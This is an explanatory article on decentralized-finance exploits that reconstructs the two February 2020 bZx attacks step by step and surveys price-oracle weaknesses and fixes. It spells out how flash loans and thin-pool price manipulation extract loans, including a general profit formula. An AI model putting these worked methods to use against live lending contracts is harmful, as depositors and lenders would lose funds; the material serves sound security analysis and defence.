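# Decentralized finance exploits and economic knowledge as a route to money

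## How lending and trading work when the rules are public programs

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, means lending, trading and other financial services run by programs on a public blockchain instead of by a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which agree on the order of new entries. *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021, later updated), a survey of the field, puts the assets in DeFi programs at about $700 million at the start of 2020 and over $150 billion in April 2022. Half of that later total was on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). Outsiders have taken large sums from these programs, including, according to the survey, $33.8 million from a platform called Harvest in October 2020 and $130 million from the lender Cream a year later. In both cases the attackers began by distorting a price.

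### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them by fixed rules. Ethereum's developer guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, describes it as code and data at a particular address and compares it to a vending machine, an analogy from Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term. A buyer who puts in the right money and presses the right button gets the snack without an employee's approval. A smart contract has a balance, like a person's account, but no person operates it. Users send it transactions, each of which runs one of its functions, and they cannot reverse them. Some projects keep special powers for their staff, such as upgrading the code or freezing it in an emergency.

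Anyone can read these programs. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 3* treats this as a requirement, because people move real money through the code and have to be able to check what it does. In *SoK*, a survey that covers attacks on DeFi, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) suspect that many users know a contract mainly through its marketing. They list every account's balance, every past transaction and the compiled code of every contract as public information, and many projects also publish their original source code. A stranger can therefore look up how much money a lender holds, on what terms it lends and where it gets its prices. The stranger can also test a transaction on a private copy of the blockchain, at no risk, before sending it for real.

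Using these programs requires no application. An account is a pair of cryptographic keys that anyone can generate on a laptop, with no name attached. A contract's author can restrict who uses it, but DeFi contracts usually accept anyone, including other contracts. One contract can borrow from a second, trade on a third and then repay the second, even if their developers have never been in contact.

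### Pools and price impact

A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers, but much of DeFi trading goes through liquidity pools. A liquidity pool is a reserve of two or more tokens (assets that the blockchain itself records) that a smart contract trades at a price set by a formula. Ordinary users, known as liquidity providers, deposit the tokens and share in the trading fees.

The simplest and most common formula is the constant-product rule. If a pool holds x units of one token and y units of another, every trade must leave x times y unchanged. The ratio of the two amounts determines the price.

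*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A pool holds 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, a token that stands for bitcoin. The product of the two amounts is 100, and the price is 1 ETH per WBTC. A trader pays in 10 ETH, so the pool now holds 20 ETH. To keep the product at 100, the pool must hold 5 WBTC, so it pays out the other 5. The trader has paid an effective price of 2 ETH per WBTC, twice the price before the trade.

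Qin and colleagues call this a slippage of 100%. Slippage is any gap between the price a trader expected and the price the trader got, and other people's trades can also cause it. The part caused by the trade itself is the price impact. Under the constant-product rule, ignoring fees, someone who pays a units of one token into a pool that holds x of it and y of another receives y × a / (x + a) of the other token, at a price of (x + a) / y each. The price beforehand was x / y, so the effective price is higher by the fraction a / x, and the impact of a given payment depends only on the size of the pool. In the example, the impact is 10 / 10, or 100%. If the pool had held 1,000 of each token, the same 10 ETH would have bought about 9.9 WBTC at 1.01 ETH each, an impact of 1%.

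Whether moving a price can be profitable depends on what happens next. The pool now holds 20 ETH and 5 WBTC, so its quoted price is 4 ETH per WBTC. If the trader sells the 5 WBTC straight back, they recover their 10 ETH, minus fees. But WBTC still costs 1 ETH in other markets, so someone else could first buy 5 WBTC elsewhere for 5 ETH and sell them to the pool for 10 ETH. This is arbitrage, profiting from a price difference between two markets, and it returns the pool to its starting balances. The second person's gain of 5 ETH equals the first trader's loss from paying 10 ETH for tokens worth 5 ETH.

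So pushing up the price in a pool at best breaks even on its own. It makes money only when someone outside the pool relies on the distorted price.

### Collateral and price oracles

Lenders rely on prices, and in DeFi they rely on little else. A bank can check a borrower's income, credit record and past dealings, but a smart contract identifies the borrower only by a string of characters. *DeFi lending* (Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that because a platform cannot screen anonymous borrowers, it makes them hand over assets worth more than the loan. *Where Are the Rates?* (2025) adds that a lender who does not know the borrower's identity can hardly sue.

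The collateral ratio is the value of the assets a borrower posts divided by the value of the loan. Aramonte and colleagues found minimum ratios of 120% to 150% on the major platforms, and most borrowers posted more than the minimum. At 150%, a loan of $100 requires $150 of collateral. Although the borrower already has more than they are asking for, the loan suits someone who wants cash without selling their ETH, or who wants to bet with borrowed money.

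The loan must be repaid before the collateral becomes worth less than the debt, so the platform sets a second, lower threshold, say 110% of the debt. Once the collateral's value drops below that, anyone may repay the loan, take the collateral and keep part of the surplus as a reward. This process, called liquidation, usually protects the lender, but not when prices fall too fast for anyone to act or when nobody finds it profitable. If the collateral then becomes worth less than the debt, the borrower has no reason to repay, and the platform's depositors bear the difference.

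Each of these steps needs a price, but a smart contract cannot look one up outside the blockchain. Contracts are designed this way because all the computers that keep the ledger must get the same result when they run the program, and outside data could make them disagree. A contract instead reads an asset's price from a source on the chain, called a price oracle. The oracle can be a company that periodically posts market prices to the chain, which the lender then has to trust, or another smart contract, such as a liquidity pool that trades the asset. In 2020, Qin and colleagues described the second method as a common one, since it fits DeFi's aim of doing without trusted third parties.

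A lender that uses a pool's current price as its oracle can also be made to lend too much when someone distorts that price. If a token is worth $50 but the oracle briefly reports $150, a lender with a collateral ratio of 150% will lend $100 against it. The borrower can keep the $100 and never repay, leaving the lender with a token worth $50. The borrower gains the other $50, less the cost of distorting the price. Werner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a pool's current price as an oracle, because moving it costs almost nothing. They consider an average over some period better, since a manipulator has to pay to keep the price distorted for longer, but this only makes manipulation more expensive and does not prevent it.

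An oracle can also cause losses without an attacker. In November 2020 the stablecoin DAI, which is meant to trade at one dollar, rose to $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro for about 20 minutes. Compound, a large DeFi lender, drew its prices partly from that exchange, and its oracle briefly priced DAI at $1.23. This made people who had borrowed DAI appear to owe 23% more. Liquidators took over positions with about $89 million in collateral, and the borrowers lost that 23% plus a 5% liquidation discount. The oracle had passed on a price at which people had actually traded, and Werner and colleagues distinguish this from corruption of the oracle itself.

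### Atomic transactions and flash loans

On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a single transaction can contain many steps across many contracts. The transaction is atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or none do. If the last step fails, the ledger stays as it was before the first, and the sender loses only the transaction fee.

Atomicity has no real counterpart in ordinary markets, where a trader who buys in one market may find that the price in the other has changed before they can sell. Qin and colleagues compare it to the trader locking every market involved until the last step is done. In the pool example, the person who pushed the price up feared that an arbitrageur would trade before they could reverse their own trade. An atomic transaction removes that risk, because the trader can move the price, do something that depends on the moved price, and reverse the first trade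 before anyone else can respond.

The same feature makes possible a kind of loan that no bank offers. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same atomic transaction. The contract lends the money in an early step and checks for repayment at the end. If the money is not there, the whole transaction fails, and as far as the ledger is concerned the loan never happened. Qin and colleagues trace the idea to a project called the Marble Protocol; the lending platform Aave began to advertise it widely in January 2020. They list three properties that ordinary credit lacks:

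- The lender runs no risk of default, apart from flaws in the contracts themselves.
- The borrower posts no collateral.
- The loan can be as large as the pool it comes from. At Aave in September 2020 that was more than $1 billion, for any borrower able to pay a transaction fee of typically a few dollars.

Aave charged 0.09% for a flash loan in 2020, and *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) gives 0.07% and 0.05% for its later versions, so the fee for borrowing a million dollars for one transaction fell from $900 to $500. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020, mostly for arbitrage and liquidations. In one of them, on 31 July, a trader borrowed about 2.05 million USDC (a dollar stablecoin), swapped it for DAI in one pool and back in another, repaid the loan and kept about 16,000 USDC.

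Price oracles would be vulnerable even without flash loans because, as Werner and colleagues stress, anyone with a large fortune could attack the same targets. Flash loans give people without a fortune access to that much money, but only for trades that begin and end inside one transaction. A trader who must hold a position for an hour, or keep a price up long enough to shift an average, has to find the capital elsewhere.

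### Economic exploits and code flaws

A code flaw is a mistake that makes a program do something its authors didn't intend, such as adding two amounts in different units, like dollars and cents. An economic exploit is an attack that profits from how prices, loans and incentives interact, even though the programs work as intended. For example, a lender may take its prices from a small pool. Its code reads the price, applies the collateral ratio and pays out the loan as its authors meant it to, but they wrongly assumed that the pool's price would always be close to what the asset is worth.

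Werner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information available to a smart contract: facts about the blockchain itself, which are certain, and estimates of facts in the outside world, such as an oracle's prices. An attacker can profit when a program differs from what its developers intended, or when an estimated price differs from the true one, whether by accident or because the attacker caused the difference. A pool's price drifting from the market is not in itself an exploit, because the pool's designers expect arbitrage to correct it. The drift becomes exploitable when a lender treats the pool's price as the true price.

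Other writers draw the line elsewhere, so their counts of "economic" or "price" attacks are hard to compare. Werner and colleagues themselves go on to reserve the word "economic" for attacks that take time and can lose the attacker money if they fail. They call any attack that fits into one atomic transaction technical, even when its whole point is to move a price, so they classify both February 2020 attacks on the lending platform bZx as technical. *Mapping the DeFi crime landscape* (2023) offers some support for this distinction, observing that an attempt on a smart contract either pays at once or does not go through, while manipulating a price usually takes more steps and more capital, with no guaranteed outcome. Two more recent papers use the phrase "business logic vulnerabilities" in nearly opposite ways. In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract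 Auditing* (2026), it covers oracle manipulation and inadequate collateral checks. In *DeFiScreener* (2026), which sorts 573 incidents, it covers problems like faulty access control, and price manipulation is the other category.

Many attacks mix the two kinds. Zhou and colleagues studied 181 incidents between April 2018 and April 2022, allowing each to have more than one cause. They found coding mistakes in 42%, flaws in the design of the financial protocol in 40%, and failures in outside services and operations, such as stolen keys, in 30%. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 276 attacks usually called price manipulation, which took place from October 2020 to March 2026 and caused losses of $524 million. It argues that in many of them the attacker first exploited an error in how the contract kept its own books, and the strange price was a result. OpenZeppelin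 (2020), a firm that audits smart contracts, also blamed the first bZx attack partly on a safety check that failed, and called the second "less of a code-level bug".

### Five inputs

These attacks rest on basic economics. Any introductory course teaches that a large purchase in a small market drives up the price, and that a loan against overvalued collateral is a bad loan. To work out how much of the gain came from this general theory and how much from the other things an attacker needed, we need to separate five inputs.

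- General theory is economic knowledge that holds for markets at large, such as price impact or arbitrage.
- Specific facts are particulars of one target: which price a given contract reads, how deep a given pool is, what the contract accepts as collateral. Zhou and colleagues separate what the public can see from what only insiders know, or the parties who put transactions in order. In DeFi most facts about a target are public, but somebody still has to find them and notice which ones matter.
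- Programming skill is the ability to turn a plan into transactions that work, in the right order and with the right amounts.
- Starting capital is the money the attacker has to put up or risk. A flash loan can replace it where the whole trade fits into one transaction.
- The ability to keep the proceeds covers everything after the trade. The ledger is public, so anyone can follow the money. Zhou and colleagues found that 56% of the attacks they studied did not happen in a single atomic step, which left defenders some time to react, and that 33 attackers had dealt with centralized exchanges in ways that might identify them. Courts and prosecutors may take an interest as well.

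## The first bZx attack, 15 February 2020

bZx was a platform for margin trading. It lent ether to traders and kept whatever they bought as security for the loan. The ether came from users who had deposited it to earn interest. At 01:38 UTC on 15 February 2020, an unknown person sent a transaction that made bZx buy about 51 WBTC at three times the market price. In the same transaction, the attacker sold other WBTC into the pool where bZx had just driven up the price. Qin and colleagues calculate that the attacker gained 1,193.69 ETH and that bZx's lenders lost 2,330.86 ETH.

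Within days, outsiders worked out what had happened, because the whole transaction was on the public ledger. One of them was Korantin Auguste, whom The Block's *bZx exploit* describes as a former Google engineer. He published an analysis on his website, Palkeo, and a copy survives as *bZx First Hack*.

### The trade, step by step

The attacker began with a flash loan of 10,000 ETH from dYdX, a margin trading exchange. dYdX did not document flash loans as a service, but they were possible because its contract checked a customer's collateral only after the last operation in a series. The interest was a tiny fraction of one ETH.

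Next the attacker posted 5,500 ETH as collateral on Compound and borrowed 112 WBTC on normal terms. WBTC then cost 36.55 ETH on the exchange Uniswap, so the collateral was worth about a third more than the debt.

In the third step, the attacker deposited 1,300 ETH on bZx and bet that WBTC would rise against ether, using fivefold leverage, which adds borrowed money to the trader's own. bZx lent the ether, spent it and the deposit on WBTC, and held the WBTC as collateral. The purchase came to 5,637.62 ETH, less than five times the deposit. Qin and colleagues do not explain the gap, though Auguste notes that bZx also set 360 ETH aside as interest. However bZx booked the money, the attacker supplied only 1,300 ETH, so the other 4,337.62 ETH spent on WBTC belonged to the lenders.

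bZx sent the order to Kyber, a service that asks several sources of tokens for a price and picks the best. According to Auguste, only Uniswap seemed to have enough WBTC to fill an order of that size. Uniswap consists of constant-product pools, and such a pool will quote a price for any order, however large. Jayanth Varma, a finance professor, explained the trade to readers from ordinary finance in *bZx attack translated into mainstream finance*. He points out that the design suits trades of perhaps 1% or 2% of the pool. This pool held 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC, so bZx was paying in twice the ether that was already there.

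By the formula in the previous section, a payment twice the size of the pool's own stock has a price impact of 200%. The exact result also depends on Uniswap's fee, which is 0.3% of what the trader pays in. The fee stays in the pool, but the formula ignores it when working out how much the trader gets. Of bZx's 5,637.62 ETH, therefore, 5,620.71 ETH counted:

77.09 × 5,620.71 / (2,817.77 + 5,620.71) = 51.35 WBTC

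bZx had paid 109.79 ETH for each WBTC, and the pool was now so short of WBTC that its quoted price was about 328 ETH. The attacker could not sell the 51.35 WBTC, because bZx was holding it as collateral. The 112 WBTC from Compound served instead. After the fee, 111.66 of them counted:

8,455.39 × 111.66 / (25.74 + 111.66) = about 6,871 ETH

The ledger shows 6,871.41 ETH, an average of 61.35 ETH per WBTC. The three states of the pool were as follows.

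| State of the Uniswap pool | ETH | WBTC | Quoted price (ETH per WBTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2,817.77 | 77.09 | 36.55 |
| After bZx's purchase | 8,455.39 | 25.74 | about 328 |
| After the attacker's sale | 1,583.98 | 137.74 | 11.50 |

The attacker repaid the 10,000 ETH flash loan with the 6,871.41 ETH from the sale and the 3,200 ETH of the loan they had not used. This left them with 71.41 ETH and ended the atomic transaction.

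Most of the profit was still locked in Compound. The attacker had 5,500 ETH there but owed 112 WBTC, and had to repay the debt to get the ether out. Over the next two days they bought WBTC in small amounts, each time repaying part of the debt and withdrawing some of the collateral. Small purchases kept the price impact low, and the attacker had little ether in hand at first. They paid a total of 4,377.72 ETH for the 112 WBTC, or about 39.08 ETH each.

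Unlike the first part, this part carried market risk. Each 1 ETH rise in the price of WBTC would have cost the attacker up to 112 ETH, and an average price of about 50 ETH would have erased the gain. Compound could also have liquidated the loan if the price had risen fast enough.

### Who gained and who lost

The attacker later paid 39.08 ETH per WBTC. At that price, the 51.35 WBTC that bZx held was worth 2,006.76 ETH, which was 3,630.86 ETH less than the 5,637.62 ETH bZx had spent on it. The attacker's deposit covered the first 1,300 ETH of that loss, and the lenders bore the remaining 2,330.86 ETH.

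The attacker had sold 112 WBTC for 6,871.41 ETH and replaced them for 4,377.72 ETH, a gain of 2,493.69 ETH. Subtracting the abandoned deposit of 1,300 ETH leaves a profit of 1,193.69 ETH. The attacker made this money on the WBTC trades and abandoned the position on bZx, which was deep in default. Some press accounts got this wrong. CryptoSlate's *DeFi lending protocol bZx exploit leads to a $1 million loss*, for example, reports that the trader closed the bZx position at a profit.

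The lenders lost about 1,137 ETH more than the attacker gained. That money was still in the Uniswap pool when the transaction ended. The pool had 1,233.79 ETH less and 60.65 WBTC more than before the attack. At 39.08 ETH each, the extra WBTC was worth 2,370 ETH, so the pool's net gain was about 1,136 ETH. The difference of less than 1 ETH between the two figures comes from rounding the price.

The pool soon lost this gain because it was now selling WBTC at 11.50 ETH, less than a third of the market price. Qin and colleagues estimate that someone could have made 26.89 WBTC by putting in 1,233.79 ETH to restore the old balances. Auguste found that many automated traders rushed to do this and that one made 315 ETH in a single transaction. Most of the money must have gone to these arbitrageurs. *bZx Hack Analysis*, another early account, suggests that Uniswap's liquidity providers also did well,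 but they earned only about 30 ETH in fees on the two large trades.

Varma could not see why the attacker had sold 112 WBTC when bZx had bought only 51. Selling about 51 would have brought the pool back to roughly its old price, and the attacker sold the rest for less than it was worth. The flash loan partly explains this. The attacker had put 5,500 ETH into Compound and 1,300 ETH into bZx, so the sale had to raise 6,800 ETH to repay dYdX, and the 112 WBTC raised only slightly more than that. But the attacker could have needed less by taking a smaller loan from Compound, which would have tied up less ether. Qin and colleagues later computed amounts that would have been more than twice as profitable.

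Published dollar figures for the attacker's profit differ. Qin and colleagues give $350,000, although 1,193.69 ETH is worth about $316,000 at the price they quote, $264.71. The Block's *DeFi exploitation season begins* (2020) gives $315,300. The security firm PeckShield calculated $355,880 in an analysis that The Bitcoin Street Journal reprinted as *bZx Hack Full Disclosure (With Detailed Profit Analysis)*. PeckShield valued ether at $280 and assumed that the attacker would need only about 4,300 ETH to pay off Compound, which made the profit 1,271 ETH.

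Estimates of the lenders' loss vary even more. Quantstamp, another security firm, estimated the shortfall at $330,154 in *Market Dynamics of the 1st bZx Hack* and at about $640,000 in *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks*. The lower figure includes both the WBTC and the attacker's 1,300 ETH deposit as collateral, but bZx had already spent the deposit on the WBTC. Auguste's estimate of about $620,000 matches the loss of 2,330.86 ETH.

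### The check that did not run

bZx's designers had foreseen that a purchase might go badly. According to Quantstamp, a borrower's collateral had to be worth at least 120% of the debt. If bZx had been able to buy at the market price, the attacker's position would have met this rule, with WBTC worth 5,637.62 ETH against a debt of 4,337.62 ETH, or 130%. At the price bZx really paid, the WBTC was worth only 46% of the debt.

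bZx's program was supposed to compare the collateral with the loan after each purchase and cancel the trade if the collateral fell short. Canceling the trade would have undone the whole attack, and the attacker would have lost a few dollars in transaction fees.

PeckShield found that the check never ran because bZx's contract skipped it for loans it classified as overcollateralized. The contract identified these loans mainly by testing whether two amounts in its record of the trade were equal. But when a customer opened a position by specifying a deposit and letting bZx calculate the loan, earlier code had already copied the first amount over the second, so the two were equal however bad the purchase was. OpenZeppelin also concluded that the contract had wrongly flagged the loan as overcollateralized.

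This was a code flaw, because bZx's developers had written a check that would have prevented the trade. Auguste called it a logic bug and insisted it was not an oracle bug. CoinDesk (2020), however, had reported on the day of the attack that the hackers exploited bZx's price oracle, and it treated the case as a warning against relying on a single oracle.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because the attack did involve a distorted price. bZx read one price from Kyber to value the position and paid another on Uniswap. Auguste looked up the prices that bZx had read and found that they matched the market. Only the price it paid was distorted, because bZx had placed such a large order. Varma makes the same point, noting that if the contract had used its outside price to value the WBTC it had just bought, it would have found that the position had a net value of about −2,300 ETH. In CoinDesk's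 *Everything you ever wanted to know about the DeFi flash loan attack*, PeckShield's chief executive, Jiang Xuxian, also blamed the code but thought that a poor price feed had not helped.

However, the flaw would have been worthless to someone who didn't understand the market. On its own, it let a customer open a position that was already insolvent and lose the whole deposit, which in this case would have been 1,300 ETH. The lenders' money went into the Uniswap pool, where the first person to sell WBTC could collect it. The attacker planned to be that person, and Quantstamp concludes that the attack needed both the bug and the market manipulation.

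### What the attacker had to know

The attacker had to understand some simple economics, namely price impact, arbitrage and limited liability, which lets a borrower walk away from a loan that is worth more than its collateral. Varma observes that each element of the trade is common in mainstream finance, where traders routinely borrow securities to sell them and lenders routinely make non-recourse loans, which give them a claim only on the collateral. He thought the new features were the combination of these steps within seconds and the ability to borrow without limit.

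The attacker also needed specific facts about five platforms. Quantstamp lists four facts about bZx and Uniswap, and the loans from dYdX and Compound required knowing two more. All these facts were public, although some were much harder to find than others.

| What the attacker had to know | Where an outsider could find it |
|---|---|
| dYdX would lend 10,000 ETH without collateral for one transaction | dYdX's contract, though not its documentation |
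| Compound would lend 112 WBTC against 5,500 ETH | Compound's terms and its stock of WBTC |
| A large deposit with fivefold leverage would make bZx place a very large order | bZx's contracts and trading terms |
| That order would end up on Uniswap | Kyber's quotes for an order of that size |
| The Uniswap pool held little WBTC | The pool's balances on the ledger |
| bZx would not check the collateral after such a purchase | bZx's contracts, or a test on a private copy of the blockchain |

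Anyone could read the size of the pool in a minute. The last fact was harder to find because it depended on how several functions passed numbers to one another. PeckShield and Auguste both explained it within about two days, so an outsider could work it out from public material. But they knew what to look for, because they knew that a trade had gone through that should have failed. The ledger doesn't record whether the attacker found the flaw by reading the code or by trying an absurdly large order on a private copy and noticing that it succeeded.

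This makes it hard to credit the gain to general economic theory alone. An economist who noticed that bZx bought WBTC in a thin pool could have predicted that a huge order would overpay, but the transaction would still have failed if the check had worked.

Programming skill mattered too, because one transaction had to pass through five platforms in the right order and end with enough ether to repay the first. The attacker was competent but made mistakes. Auguste found that a later withdrawal failed because the attacker converted the amount into Ethereum's smallest unit twice, and so asked for a billion billion times too much.

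The attacker needed almost no capital of their own. Qin and colleagues put the fees for the attack and the 74 transactions that followed at about 0.5 ETH, or $132. Without the flash loan, the attacker would have needed 6,800 ETH, then worth about $1.8 million.

The attacker used a new account first funded through a mixer, a service that hides where money came from, and Auguste could not trace the funds further. Varma thought anonymity was not the main obstacle to bZx recovering its loss. Most of the profit sat publicly visible on Compound for up to two days, as the surplus on a loan to the same person who had just defaulted on bZx. In ordinary finance, a court might treat the two borrowers as one and let bZx collect from the other account. Neither contract provided for this, so bZx could claim only the 51.35 WBTC it already held.

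### bZx's response

Most of the bZx team was at ETHDenver, an Ethereum conference in Colorado. The team used an administrator key to take down Fulcrum, its lending and trading service. CoinDesk reported that this happened at 07:00 UTC, more than five hours after the transaction. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol bZx exploited, ‘a portion of ETH lost’* (2020) quotes co-founder Kyle Kistner as saying that the pause covered everything "except for lending and unlending". Lenders could therefore still withdraw their money.

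Many lenders tried to withdraw. In messages that Finance Magnates reproduced, bZx described "a panic and a run" and argued that the pool would stay healthy as long as the borrower's interest was paid. bZx's books showed an open loan with interest already set aside, and the loss would appear only when someone closed it. But the attacker had no reason to pay back 4,337.62 ETH to recover WBTC worth less than half as much. Lenders who withdrew early got the full amount, while those who stayed had to rely on bZx to cover the shortfall. bZx promised that users would lose nothing. Its plans included selling the remaining collateral, building up an insurance fund and spreading any leftover loss across the platform's users.

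bZx then made three changes, which CryptoSlate quotes from its official account of the attack. The contract would now run the collateral check even on loans that it took to be overcollateralized. bZx also withdrew the product that the attacker had used for the bet on WBTC, and it set a maximum size for trades. The first change repaired the flaw. The limit on trade size dealt with the economics behind it, since a smaller order has a smaller price impact even if another check fails.

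Critics thought the flaw came from how bZx wrote its software. DeFi newsletter writer Kerman Kohli reported in *Announcing DeFi Audits & The Holistic bZx Post-Mortem* that bZx had commissioned one security audit since its launch, had changed its contracts many times afterwards and did not use automated tests. Kistner accepted part of this in March, saying in The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020) that full testing and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could have caught the skipped check.

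After the three changes, bZx still took its prices from Kyber, which drew on small pools. Those prices had been correct during the first attack, but three days later a second attacker distorted them.

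## The second bZx attack, 18 February 2020

The second attack took place at 03:13 UTC on 18 February 2020 and, like the first, used a single transaction. The attacker raised the price at which bZx valued a token, borrowed ether against that token and never repaid. Unlike in the first attack, bZx did not buy anything. Qin and colleagues calculate that the attacker gained 2,381.41 ETH ($634,900) and that bZx's lenders lost about 2,700 ETH. Quantstamp found no evidence that the same person carried out both attacks.

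### The trade, step by step

The token was sUSD, a dollar stablecoin that the trading platform Synthetix issues. The attacker could buy it in three places. One was the Depot, a Synthetix contract that sold sUSD at about a dollar each until its stock ran out. The other two were a Uniswap pool with 879.76 ETH and 243,441 sUSD, and a reserve that used its own formula to raise its price as people bought. Kyber, the service that bZx consulted for prices, drew on these two.

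One ETH was then worth 268.30 sUSD. The attacker's holdings changed as follows.

| Step | ETH held afterwards | sUSD held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx itself | 7,500.00 | 0 |
| Pays 540 ETH into the Uniswap pool, getting 171.15 sUSD per ETH | 6,960.00 | 92,421 |
| Pays 360 ETH to the Kyber reserve, getting 176.62 sUSD per ETH | 6,600.00 | 156,004 |
| Pays 3,517.86 ETH to the Depot, getting 268.30 sUSD per ETH | 3,082.14 | 1,099,841 |
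| Posts all the sUSD at bZx and borrows 6,799.27 ETH | 9,881.41 | 0 |
| Repays the flash loan | 2,381.41 | 0 |

In the first two purchases, the attacker paid 900 ETH for sUSD worth 581 ETH. This left so little sUSD in Kyber's two sources that one ETH bought only 106.05 sUSD from the pool and 108.44 from the reserve. bZx took its price from those sources, so it now valued sUSD at about 2.47 times the market price. The Depot's price did not change with trades elsewhere, and the attacker bought most of the collateral there at the normal rate.

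bZx required collateral worth 150% of a loan. At 108.44 sUSD per ETH, that meant 162.66 sUSD for each ETH borrowed, or a loan of about 6,762 ETH. The loan that Qin and colleagues report is half a percent larger, which implies that bZx read a price slightly below 108. At the market price the collateral was worth only 4,099.30 ETH, so the lenders lost the remaining 2,699.97 ETH.

The lenders lost 318.56 ETH more than the attacker gained, which is exactly what the attacker overpaid in the first two purchases. That money went to the two sources and to whoever later traded their prices back to normal. Mudit (2020) pointed out in *bZx Hacked Again! Hacker made more than 2378 ETH*, an analysis from the day of the attack, that the attacker might have owned some of the sUSD on sale there and so recovered part of the money.

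Auguste also analyzed this attack, and a copy of his account survives as *bZx Second Hack*. He thought the attacker could have made more by first reversing the purchases that had moved the price. That seems wrong, because the 156,004 sUSD from those purchases secured a loan of about 964 ETH, while selling it back would have returned at most the 900 ETH it had cost. Auguste also gives a much worse rate for the Depot purchase, 157 sUSD per ETH, because he counts its price as 6,000 ETH. The overview in the same account gives 3,518 ETH, which agrees with Qin and colleagues. Mudit explains that the attacker used only 4,418 of the 7,500 ETH in the flash loan because the Depot had run out of sUSD.

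### When a distorted price pays

The same arithmetic applies to any lender that values collateral at a price someone can move. Suppose that an attacker posts c units of a token. The true price of one unit is p, the lender reads a false price m, the collateral ratio is r, and moving the price costs K. The lender hands over cm/r. The attacker abandons collateral worth cp, so:

gain = cm/r − cp − K

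In the February trade, the loan (cm/r) was 6,799.27 ETH, the collateral (cp) was worth 4,099.30 ETH, and K was 318.56 ETH. Subtracting the collateral and K from the loan gives 2,381.41 ETH.

If K is small, the attacker gains whenever the price error, m/p, exceeds the collateral ratio, r. A lender with a ratio of 1.5 is still covered if it overvalues the collateral by 40%, but loses money if it overvalues it by more than 50%. In this attack the error was 2.47, so each ETH of collateral brought in about 1.65 ETH of loan. Allowing for K, the attacker needed an error of about 1.62.

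The gain grows with c, but K does not, so the attacker wants as much collateral as possible at the true price. The Depot mattered so much because it sold plenty of sUSD at a dollar, while bZx took its price from two sources that 900 ETH could distort. The attacker was also limited by how much bZx could lend, which Qin and colleagues found was 11,086 ETH. A program they later wrote found amounts that would have more than doubled the profit.

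A higher collateral ratio is a weaker defense than it looks, because of how a constant-product pool sets its price. Someone who pays a units of ether into a pool that holds x multiplies the quoted price by (1 + a/x)², so a payment of 61% of the pool's ether, as here, raises the price about 2.6 times. If the attacker never trades back, multiplying the price by e costs

K = x(√e − 1)² / √e

A 2.47-fold price error costs the attacker 21% of the pool's ether. A tenfold error costs about 1.5 times the pool's ether, which is seven times as much, and lets the attacker borrow four times as much against each unit of collateral. In a thin market, the pool holds so little ether that neither cost is much of an obstacle.

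An attacker who reverses the first trade within the same transaction pays only fees. The security researcher samczsun gives an example in *So you want to use a price oracle* (2020). When ether costs $400, a borrower pushes the price in the lender's oracle up to $1,733.33 and then posts 375 ETH as collateral. At a collateral ratio of 1.5, the lender pays out $433,333 instead of $100,000, and the borrower then reverses the first trade. By the formula, a borrower who abandons the collateral, worth $150,000, gains $283,333, less fees.

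### The warning of September 2019

samczsun had described this weakness, and named bZx, five months before the attack. His article *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit* sorts price oracles into five kinds, according to where the price comes from and who can update it.

| Kind of oracle | How it gets a price | Users in September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-chain centralized | One account, usually the project's own, posts outside prices | Compound and Synthetix, for most assets |
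| Off-chain decentralized | Several outside sources post prices and the contract combines them | Maker, the issuer of DAI, for ether |
| On-chain centralized | The contract reads an exchange on the blockchain, but only when an authorized account tells it to | dYdX and Nuo, for some assets |
| On-chain decentralized | The contract reads an exchange on the blockchain, and anyone can make it do so | DDEX for DAI, bZx for everything |
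| Constant | The contract always uses the same price | Most of these projects, for the stablecoin USDC |

samczsun, in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, objected to the fourth kind. If anyone can make the contract read the price, an attacker can choose the moment, and a price can be far from normal for a moment at little or no cost. He traced the mistake to two meanings of an accurate rate. For an exchange, a rate is accurate if someone can trade at it. A lender needs a rate close to what the collateral is really worth, and the exchange never promised that.

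He tested the argument on private copies of the blockchain, so nobody lost money. DDEX, a trading platform that was trying out loans to traders, had begun to accept DAI on 9 September 2019. In his test, its oracle's price for DAI rose to $16.06, and about 2,435 DAI was then enough to borrow all 122 ETH on offer. DDEX responded by keeping its oracle's DAI price between $0.95 and $1.05. At a collateral ratio of 1.5, an attacker cannot profit from an error that small. But if DAI's market price fell below about $0.63, the oracle would still report $0.95, and borrowers could profit without moving any price.

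Fixing bZx took several attempts. bZx had tried to protect itself by accepting prices only from sources that Kyber's staff had approved, assuming that those sources would give correct prices.

- samczsun first showed that one approved source, for a little-traded token called WAX, took its price from orders that anyone could place. The test gained about 1,171 ETH. bZx then drew up a list of tokens it would accept as collateral.
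- DAI was on the list, and Kyber took a price for it from another exchange with open orders. This test gained 2,446 ETH. bZx switched to Maker's price for loans between DAI and ether, and extended the fix after samczsun found that it left out loans in other tokens.
- A third test used the token REP, which Kyber priced from a Uniswap pool. A large purchase raised its price about 98-fold, and the test gained 2,426 ETH. bZx dropped the previous fix and began comparing the price for buying a token with the price for selling it. If the gap was too wide, bZx refused the loan.

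The last check works as long as one source still has an unmanipulated price. If someone has driven up a token's price in one pool, Kyber sends sellers there for the high price but sends buyers to another source that still charges the old one. The two prices no longer match, so bZx refuses the loan. samczsun noted that the check needed at least one source per token that nobody could manipulate, and he believed that every token on the list had one at the time.

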